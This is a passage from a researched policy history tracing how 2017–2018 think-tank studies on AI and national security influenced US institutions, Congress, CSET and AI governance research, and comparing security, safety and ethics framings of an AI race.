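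The studies could still have affected what the JAIC did, because Greg Allen became its chief of strategy and communications. In April 2020 the JAIC published a 20-page introduction to AI that Allen had written for defence officials. Allen assured them that they could understand AI well enough for their work without advanced mathematics or programming. Ilachinski strongly disagreed, and complained that Allen had spent less than a page on AI's limitations, technical problems and ethics. The criticism is fair, because Allen had urged the Pentagon to create AI safety organisations in 2017.

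The JAIC was also slow to set rules for the rest of the department. It missed a March 2020 deadline for a framework to govern AI, and the Pentagon's inspector general found gaps in its oversight that summer. In July its acting director announced the JAIC would move from uses such as predicting equipment failures to supporting combat operations. The Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

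### Congress and its researchers

In March 2018 Representative Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI and security. She chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats, where Scharre had testified in January about China's technology. Congress added the commission to its annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 13 August.

Scharre's testimony is the most plausible route from CNAS to the bill, though nothing shows that it gave Stefanik the idea. The last part of the CNAS series, published on 25 July, came too late to do so, since it mentions that she had already introduced her bill. On the same day, the House Armed Services Committee published a summary of the final defence act, which also gave the government more power to review foreign investment in American technology companies. CNAS was recommending this change,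 but it would have happened without the recommendation.

Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work was his deputy. Matheny and Andrew Moore were also members. Work and Moore were the two leaders of the CNAS task force, and Work had intended the CNAS series to guide it. Their membership is therefore a strong link between the series and the commission.

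In November 2019 the commission proposed five priorities: research, military and intelligence uses, talent, protection of American technology, and cooperation with other countries. These match much of what CNAS had recommended. But the commission also included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, who had their own views, and almost any panel on a new technology will recommend more research and better recruitment.

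The best citation evidence comes from CRS, whose analysts write for members of Congress. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force officer on a fellowship there, wrote the first version of its report on AI and national security in 2018, and Kelley Sayler updated it in November 2019. The update cites Allen and Chan in at least ten footnotes and Kania in at least ten. For example, CRS cited Allen and Chan on the dual use of image recognition.

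CRS also interviewed Scharre in September 2017 and Matheny two weeks later. Matheny had been the client for the Belfer study, so his interview and the study were not fully independent sources. Where they agreed, both may have reflected the same opinion.

Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports explain policy options to members of Congress and generally avoid recommending one. On military AI spending, for instance, CRS gave the case for a bigger budget and the objection that companies were already doing much of the work. Its footnotes cite the studies, which shows that they reached the researchers who advise Congress but doesn't show whether they changed any votes.

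A paper written for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (2019) recommended the CNAS series as a useful overview of how AI would affect different areas of security, and summarised those areas in an annex.

### The American AI Initiative and the CNAS recommendations

CNAS's first recommendation was a national AI strategy. As CNAS acknowledged, the White House was already moving in this direction. It had held an AI summit, made AI a research priority and announced plans to study how the United States could keep its lead.

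On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. It directed the government to invest in research, open up AI resources, remove barriers to innovation, train workers, and promote an international environment that favoured American AI. The Pentagon published its own AI strategy the next day.

Most of these aims resemble something on the CNAS list, but the Obama administration's AI reports of 2016 had covered much of the same ground, so the only evidence of CNAS's influence is the timing. Some CNAS authors had used a similar resemblance to argue that China's AI strategy reflected the main principles of the Obama reports, but that reasoning could link almost any AI strategy to almost any earlier one.

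CNAS made eleven recommendations to the government:

- **Strategy:** adopt a national AI strategy.
- **Research:** update the 2016 research plan and write a separate one for national security.
- **Funding:** pay for security research that companies are unlikely to fund, and track the spending across agencies.
- **Acquisitions:** make it easier for agencies to buy and use AI, building on efforts such as Project Maven.
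- **Safety:** invest more in AI safety, and have red teams test AI tools before agencies use them.
- **Metrics:** measure AI progress around the world and how quickly AI spreads.
- **Education:** support science and technical education, including trade schools, and help workers adapt to automation.
- **Immigration:** attract the best foreign AI researchers and encourage them to stay.
- **Data:** write rules that balance privacy, innovation and security.
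- **Competition:** protect intellectual property, restrict sensitive exports and reform the review of foreign investment.
- **Norms:** work with allies on international principles for the safe use of AI in national security.

The list is sensible but hard to use as a plan. CNAS did not rank the recommendations or estimate their cost, and it left most of them to "the U.S. government" in general, whereas Allen and Chan had usually named the agency that should act. Some of the CNAS recommendations also conflict. For example, attracting and keeping foreign researchers makes it harder for a country to keep its technology secret, and CNAS did not explain which aim should take priority.

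### What AI governance researchers took from the studies

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage AI. The field was very small in 2018, and its researchers quickly noticed the think-tank studies.

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran a two-week research course at Yale in May 2018 and turned its readings into a public list. *Syllabus* (Zwetsloot 2018) lists the Belfer study first and Horowitz's article second, and its opening section also includes Danzig's report, Scharre's book and the CRS report. Kania's study appears under China, and Geist and Lohn's under arms control. A newcomer who followed the list would have learned about AI and security largely from these authors.

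One reason was that there was little else to read. Zwetsloot noted that few people had studied AI races or the effect of AI on arms control. He also included sections on nuclear technology, cyber and biotechnology, three of the four cases in the Belfer study, but he warned against very abstract comparisons such as "AI is like electricity", which Horowitz and CNAS preferred. He thought it was more useful to compare specific problems, such as the difficulty of checking compliance with agreements on AI and on biotechnology.

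The other important document was a research agenda published in August 2018 by Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI described it as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce the field.

In the Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance*, Dafoe cited Danzig on accidents in complex military systems. He used Geist and Lohn's study to illustrate what he called "systemic risk", or harm from the way states or companies interact. AI could make nuclear war more likely by changing the military balance before governments had time to adjust, even if every system worked properly and nobody misused one. This idea is probably the most valuable one the field took from these studies, because a developer cannot find such a risk by testing a single model.

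Dafoe recommended the CNAS series and Horowitz's article as reading on near-term security problems. He saw many of these problems as milder versions of ones that much more powerful AI might cause. His ideas about such AI drew heavily on earlier work, especially *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also gave far more space than CNAS did to how states could avoid or end an AI race. He found useful examples and warnings in the think-tank studies, but the field's basic ideas came from other work.

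Some overlaps are not evidence of influence. Dafoe suggested studying the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, which Allen and Chan had also discussed. The episode is well known among people who study arms control, so he could easily have chosen it without reading them.

### The founding of CSET

The clearest documented use of any of the studies was in founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny set up at Georgetown University. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start it. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the foundation's support that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* described CSET as the largest American centre for AI and policy.

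Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It shared Danzig's view that people in national security often care too much about technological superiority. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or "emergent effects", such as an arms race or pressure to strike first. It believed that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make those risks much worse, and that well-informed officials might reduce them.

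This links one of the 2018 studies directly to a very large grant. But the foundation had funded Danzig because it already agreed with him, so the report probably did not change the foundation's views.

Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice on AI, and that CSET could bring on harmful regulation by drawing attention to the subject. The grant relied heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021. The foundation had given CSET another $8 million that January, and it added $38.92 million in August, for a total of almost $102 million. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists CSET's announcement that month that its funding had passed $100 million.

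CSET's founding staff knew the subject well, but they came largely from government and from groups close to its funder, Open Philanthropy. Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA, and William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI, Dafoe's centre. GovAI also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the same foundation supported Danzig's report, CSET and part of the academic research.

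In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, a CSET paper that went beyond Danzig's concerns, Hwang (2020) asked how democracies could compete with authoritarian states that collect data easily and do not need public consent to use AI. He proposed that the United States fund research that would favour democracies. This research would reduce the amount of data AI needs, make AI less useful for controlling a population, and make it fairer, more private or easier to understand so that voters would accept it.

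Allen, Danzig, Matheny and Scharre all commented on drafts of Hwang's proposal. It resembles Allen and Chan's suggestion that the United States shape military AI to its advantage, but the fact that Allen commented does not show that the idea came from him. Part of the proposal has held up less well, because China's stock of data has mattered less than Hwang expected. The centre that published it was soon giving advice on how to stay ahead, even though its funder had worried about an obsession with superiority, but Hwang's plan would also have made AI safer in some ways.

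### Where the people went

| Person | In 2017 or 2018 | Later work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | CSET, then the Biden White House | President of RAND, from 2022 |
| Greg Allen | Author of the Belfer study, then at CNAS | JAIC | Senior adviser at CSIS |
| Michael Horowitz | Professor who also wrote for CNAS | Pentagon, 2022 to 2025 | University of Pennsylvania |
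| Paul Scharre | Head of CNAS's technology programme | Stayed at CNAS | Executive vice president of CNAS |
| Andrew Lohn | Author of the RAND study | CSET | Senior fellow at CSET |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Author of the reading list | CSET | Head of the Horizon Institute for Public Service |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of GovAI | Left Oxford in 2021 | Google DeepMind |

Matheny's career connects the most institutions. He coordinated technology policy at the White House, and others from CSET also joined the Biden administration. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at the National Security Council, where he helped develop the chip export controls.

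Horowitz had the most direct opportunity to carry out his own recommendations. He led the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original version in 2012. Horowitz also worked on a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States introduced in February 2023 and more than 50 countries later endorsed.

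The declaration is close to the international norms that CNAS had called for, and one of the CNAS authors helped write it. This is the strongest example of the same person working on both the studies and government policy. But Horowitz and Scharre had worked on autonomous weapons for years before 2018, so they did not get the idea from the CNAS series, which is better evidence of what they already wanted to do.

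Zwetsloot's work through the Horizon Institute may matter more in the long run. The institute places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its influence on AI policy will be hard to measure because advisers' names seldom appear on the decisions they affect.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Who made it | What had happened by December 2026 |
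|---|---|---|
| National strategy | CNAS | The American AI Initiative in 2019, and a new plan in July 2025 |
| More AI research | Both | A $2 billion DARPA campaign in 2018 and an updated national research plan in 2019 |
| Long-term analysis | Belfer | Much of it at CSET, with private money |
| Buying AI from companies | CNAS | Wider use of Maven, and contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers in 2025 |
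| Safety bodies and testing | Both | An AI security centre at the National Security Agency in 2023 and a civilian safety institute in 2024, but a much smaller weapons-testing office from 2025 |
| Research on "counter-AI" | Belfer | DARPA and IARPA programmes on deceived or sabotaged AI from 2019 |
| Tools against forgery | Belfer | DARPA programmes, the first of which began before the study |
| Measuring AI progress | CNAS | Official tests of Chinese models from 2025, with much of the other work done privately or in Britain |
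| Attracting foreign talent | CNAS | Easier visas for AI experts from 2023, then a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas in 2025 |
| Controls on investment and exports | CNAS | Stricter investment reviews from 2018 and chip export controls from 2022 |
| Limits by treaty | Belfer, which asked only for a study | No treaty on military AI |
| International norms | CNAS | The 2023 declaration, and agreements with China in 2024 and 2026 |

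Governments did more to strengthen the United States than to make AI safer. This may be because companies and commanders argue for research and purchasing programmes, while a safety office mostly creates work for other people. The United States had a similar record with older technologies.

The safety bodies also lack the authority that Allen and Chan considered essential. The centre at the National Security Agency gives advice on protecting AI systems, and the civilian institute tests companies' models by voluntary agreement. Neither can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Independent testing inside the Pentagon became weaker in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees the testing of major weapons to about half its size.

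CNAS wanted the government to track foreign AI, partly to avoid being taken by surprise, but this tracking came late. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. A good official programme might have given some warning, though DeepSeek's earlier models and papers were already public and few people outside the field were paying attention to them.

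The record on norms is mixed. The United States promoted its own declaration in 2023, but in February 2026 it declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. China did not sign either. The two countries' agreements with each other have so far been narrower or less detailed than CNAS had in mind.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own soon afterwards within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both institutes tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They changed their names in 2025.

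The British government renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. It told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute had already been testing AI for weapons and hacking risks, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI.

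The American change went further. In June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main contact for companies that want the government to test their models. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but most of the centre's tasks were about security. It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI, and compare American systems with those of rivals. It would also oppose foreign regulations it considered burdensome to American companies.

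That September CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. This is close to the kind of measurement CNAS had asked for, but no evidence connects it to the CNAS report. CAISI also promotes American AI, which gives it a conflict of interest when it evaluates foreign competitors, so it helps that AISI and private groups run similar comparisons.

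Allen and Chan had expected the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to take up AI safety, but to some extent civilian safety institutes took on national security work instead. This may protect the institutes' budgets, since governments more readily fund defence against weapons and hackers than research on problems that have not yet appeared.

### American strategy since 2025

President Trump replaced the Biden administration's approach to AI soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. It groups more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres and power stations, and leadership abroad. The plan describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

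Much of it would have been familiar to CNAS researchers in 2018. It covers research, worker training, military adoption, export controls and the testing of powerful models for security risks, and it calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. More recently, CNAS researchers wrote recommendations for the programme to sell American AI abroad.

The Trump administration's policies differ from CNAS's recommendations mainly on talent and regulation. CNAS wanted to make the United States more attractive to foreign researchers, but the new visa fee makes them more expensive to hire. CNAS also wanted Congress to pass appropriate regulations, but the administration has mostly tried to remove rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

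The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January 2026, is further from Danzig's advice. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within weeks of their release. He judged that moving too slowly was a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI, which is nearly the same reasoning Danzig had warned against.

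## The security framing against safety and ethics framings

Hegseth's preference for speed makes sense if the worst outcome is losing to a rival. People who worry mainly about accidents or human rights tend to disagree with him. The two sides start from different problems and expect different people to solve them, so better estimates of the risks would not settle the disagreement.

| Framing | Problem | Who should act | Remedy |
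|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival state gains power through AI | Defence and intelligence officials, with help from companies | Research money, faster military adoption, export controls |
| Safety | AI does something its makers did not intend, and at worst escapes their control | Developers, and governments able to stop them | Testing, research on control, slower releases, agreements between rivals |
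| Ethics | People use AI to wrong others, for example by killing, spying or discriminating | Legislators, companies and their staff | Bans, legal rights, refusing to build some products |

The three framings raise different concerns about Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for sorting drone video. A security official worries that China will have a better version. A safety engineer wants to know how often the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle, and whether anyone would notice. Someone with an ethical objection may still object even if the software never makes a mistake, because it helps an army choose whom to kill.

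Most people combine security, safety and ethics concerns, as Danzig did when he made a safety argument to security officials. They disagree mainly about which concern should take priority when two conflict.

### Race rhetoric and actual races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, made the best-known early case against describing AI development as a race. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. But they distinguished the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race, because the rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing.

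Deciding how to use a powerful technology takes long discussion among many people, and warning that an enemy is about to win tends to cut that discussion short. Such warnings can also start the race they describe. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies believed the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had, but Kennedy's government still went on to order about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

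An actual race might also bring governments into conflict and lead competitors to neglect safety and governance. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried too that the winner could gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman helps explain how rhetoric and racing are connected. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as evidence that competition encourages recklessness. In the model, several teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Another variable, "enmity" (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival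 to build a safe AI first as to do so itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*, the leader will choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, because its rival is less willing to take risks to overtake it.

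Race rhetoric probably raises enmity. Officials who believe that defeat would be a catastrophe will accept risks they would otherwise refuse, even if the technical gap stays the same. However, the model is very simple and assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, which is an awkward result for people who want more openness.

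Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed describing AI as a shared project for the global good and cooperating on its use where mistakes could kill people. They also wanted developers to show the public that they were acting responsibly, and they encouraged researchers to challenge the portrayal of AI development as a race. These suggestions are reasonable but brief, and they give a defence minister little guidance on what to do if a rival races anyway.

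### The reply that rivalry is real

Defenders of the security framing usually answer that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Kania called competition a reality and AI a "strategic technology". She doubted that any major military would give up a technology so important and fast-changing.

People outside Washington also held this view. The British investor Ian Hogarth argued in *AI Nationalism* (2018) that rapid progress in machine learning could destabilise relations between states. Five years later he became the first chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, so the same person could take both security and safety concerns seriously.

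Some people go further and argue that racing can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and make the most powerful systems safe. The model partly supports this argument, because a larger lead allows a higher safety level. But trying to extend the lead is also likely to increase enmity, which lowers it.

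Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States get far ahead without attacking first. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for moving fast in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments are more likely to miscalculate because nobody knows how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that unbridled competition "invites disaster". Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to tell when AGI has arrived, which seems doubtful, since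 some researchers say it already has and others think it is decades away.

### Does AI competition meet the definition of an arms race?

Opponents of military AI helped popularise the phrase "AI arms race", which officials later used to ask for more funding. In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers wrote that humanity had to decide whether to start such a race or prevent it.

Kania, Horowitz and Scharre, who all wrote for CNAS, disliked the term "arms race" or wanted to qualify it. Kania called it too simple because AI is not a weapon, and because lost jobs might disrupt societies more than any AI weapon. Horowitz kept the term, but in Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) he expected "many AI arms races" as countries and armed groups developed software for particular tasks, rather than a single contest between the United States and China. His version describes the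 technology better, but it is so broad that almost any military software project could count.

Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* (2019), published in Foreign Affairs, that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he tested the term "arms race" against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979.

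| Wallace's condition | Does it fit American and Chinese military AI? |
|---|---|
| The two states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other | Yes |
| They have roughly comparable capabilities | Arguably |
| Rivalry, not domestic politics or business, drives the spending | Only in part |
| Military spending in both grows abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year instead of 4 to 5 | No, in 2021 |

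Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that in a year would have raised total military spending by only about 0.7 per cent. AI spending alone could therefore hardly meet Wallace's condition, which is better suited to battleships and missiles than to software.

The Pentagon's budget request for AI alone, however, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). This growth is well above Wallace's threshold, but it started from a small base, and there is no reliable Chinese figure for comparison.

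Total American military spending has also started to grow faster. The Trump administration requested about $1 trillion for defence in 2026, roughly 13 per cent more than the year before, but only about $13 billion of that was for autonomous systems. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in 2025. A general arms race may be starting, but AI would be a small part of it.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which political scientists use when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In a competition for speed, for example, each army may hand decisions to machines to keep up with the other. Neither gains an advantage, and the competition could lead to a flash war.

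He also feared that armies would take shortcuts in testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000.

The Osprey case supports Scharre's concern about testing but not his concern about race rhetoric. No rival was about to field a similar aircraft, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Armed forces also accept more accidents than most organisations do. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. If governments stopped talking about an arms race, they would remove only one of several reasons to hurry.

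Scharre wanted the United States to test its systems properly, tell other countries that it was doing so, and avoid claims about an arms race that might encourage them to rush. He did not want the United States to stop competing.

### Google's staff and its AI principles

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven and promise never to "build warfare technology". Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

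Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to pursue weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, or uses that violated international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google's pledge on weapons covered technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. Maven's software sorted video, so Google could probably have argued that the pledge did not apply. The Pentagon also found other suppliers, most importantly Palantir, so the protest changed who built Maven but did not stop it.

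Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the success of such campaigns to AI researchers' shared culture and to their bargaining power, since companies badly needed a small number of skilled people who were hard to replace. This explanation implies that protests will fail when staff are easier to replace or when a company cares less about losing them. Later events at Google fit it fairly well. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

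In February 2025 Google removed its list of forbidden uses, including the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change by citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The revised principles still included commitments to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

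Commercial motives may have mattered as much, since other AI companies were already seeking defence work. Google was one of the four developers that won Pentagon contracts that July. But the company justified dropping an ethical commitment in the language of national rivalry. Staff pressure had produced the original list, and only further pressure could have stopped Google from deleting it.

### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's ethics principles

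The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012, wanted a law, rather than a company policy, against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its supporters argued that machines cannot apply the laws of war properly, that nobody could be held responsible for their mistakes, and that letting a machine decide to kill a person offends human dignity. Better software might resolve the first objection but not the last.

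In 2018 AI researchers boycotted a South Korean university over its work with an arms manufacturer, but ended the boycott within days, after the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons. Governments were much harder to persuade. Kania reported that 26 states supported a ban by April 2018, but doubted that it would succeed because states had not agreed on what to ban, had no good way to detect cheating, and could build simple autonomous weapons from commercial parts.

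More than 120 states have since backed some kind of treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and the Secretary-General set 2026 as the target for an agreement. No treaty exists, so Kania's doubts have so far proved justified. But the growing support suggests that the problem is resistance from the states with the most advanced weapons, more than a general lack of agreement.

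The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, suggested a compromise. Armed forces would concentrate on AI outside the "kill chain", the steps that lead to an attack, in areas such as logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity, and would share their safety research with civilians. Many critics of military AI could accept this, but the boundary is hard to draw. In Maven, for example, an analyst may use the same labelled video to protect a convoy or to pick a target.

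The Pentagon adopted its own ethics principles in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, which Eric Schmidt chaired, had drafted them after consulting the public and experts. They require military AI to be:

- **Responsible:** people use judgment and remain accountable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon tries to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the system works and can audit it.
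- **Reliable:** the system has a defined use, and engineers test it for that use.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Apart from the one on bias, most of the principles would be familiar to an aircraft safety engineer. None of them prohibits the Pentagon from building a particular weapon. They therefore address fears of faulty AI much better than objections to automated killing.

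The principles also depend on testing. A RAND review for Congress found in 2019 that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and worked as intended. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a framework for testing and monitoring. Hegseth's later cuts to the weapons-testing office made the principle on reliability harder to keep.

Scharre noted that some defence leaders described safety and ethics as a burden that America's rivals did not carry. He replied that reliable weapons are an advantage in the long run. This is probably the best way to persuade a general, but Chatham House (2023) identified a weakness in such arguments. A government that values ethics as a way to get ahead of its rivals has no reason to keep an ethical rule once breaking it looks more useful.

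### How often newspapers described a race

CSET studied the framing of AI in the news twice. For *Mainframes* (2020), it searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. It also recorded whether each writer used the idea to explain events, used it to call for action, or criticised it. The number of articles describing AI as a competition rose, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the idea to explain events. Calls for action and criticism were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news.

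In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and they used keywords to look for four framings in those articles.

| Framing | What articles describe | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between states or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
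| World Without Work | Machines replacing workers | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating great wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that act without supervision | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was clearly the most common framing, and in 2020 it was about as common as the other three combined. Killer Robots was nearly as common as Competition in 2015, when the campaign for a ban was very active, but was the least common of the four by 2020. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles used none of the four framings, and many of these were plain financial reports or product announcements.

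The search probably missed many examples. When Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 of the articles, they found six that the search should arguably have counted. If the rest were similar, the search missed nearly 3,000 articles, almost as many as the 3,207 it found, and the framings appear in about 5 per cent of AI articles instead of 2.6. Six articles are too few for a precise estimate, but the main finding holds at either figure.

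The researchers also defined "Competition" broadly. They looked for words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race" close to a mention of AI, so they counted contests between companies as well as between countries. About 30 per cent of the uses came from the press release services PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, where companies are more likely to promote their position in the market than to warn about China. The New York Times used "Killer Robots" slightly more often than "Competition". The database did not include The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post.

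Imbrie and colleagues suggested that talk of competition in specialist publications may have spread to the general press. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not trace any phrase or argument from one to the other. They found that most coverage was neutral, but race rhetoric could still have had considerable influence, because a few articles can matter a great deal if members of Congress read them. Both studies end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which greatly increased news coverage of AI.

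### Who promotes the race narrative

Newer research pays more attention to who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer's article, based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote, describes how technology companies used China to argue for what they wanted. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

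*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a common argument that a government should remove regulations because they slow down its own developers. In 2025, for instance, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden companies with European-style rules.

There is clearer evidence that people make this argument than that it determines policy. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models instead of risky uses.

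The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants strict limits on selling chips to China so that China does not reach AGI first. Nvidia wants to sell the chips so that the world, including China, depends on American technology. Both say they are helping the United States win, so a politician who accepts the race narrative still has to choose between nearly opposite policies.

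Transformer also argues that the narrative misrepresents China. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. China's current five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards AGI, and Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. This fits Ding's view that spreading AI within a country matters more than inventing it.

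The evidence does not rule out that China is racing to build AGI. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, several Chinese companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, and their models are only months behind. A company's warning can also be true even if the company profits from it. The evidence is stronger against the claim that the Chinese government has staked everything on reaching AGI first than against the claim that the two countries are serious rivals.

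Chinese criticism of the race metaphor also calls for some caution. Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asked whether the two powers could compete without seeking domination or permanent confrontation. The question is fair, but the article appeared in Beijing Review, a state magazine, and a country slightly behind gains if the leader stops trying to extend its lead.

#### Can the narrative make itself true?

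In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) published an anthology whose contributors reject the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between countries. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported that they worry less about whether AI is accurately described as a race than about whether describing it that way could make it one.

Katzke (2025) explains more clearly how this could happen, using what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

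Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country assigns a value of 4 to joint restraint, 3 to racing alone, 2 to a race between both, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Race rhetoric lowers each side's estimate of that chance, so two countries that would both prefer restraint could still end up racing.

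Katzke concludes that cooperation is achievable and discusses ways to verify and enforce an agreement. Cooperation depends on both governments seeing a race to superintelligence as very dangerous. A government that thinks it could win safely will prefer racing alone to joint restraint, and better inspections will not be enough to change its mind.

### Safety arguments in security terms

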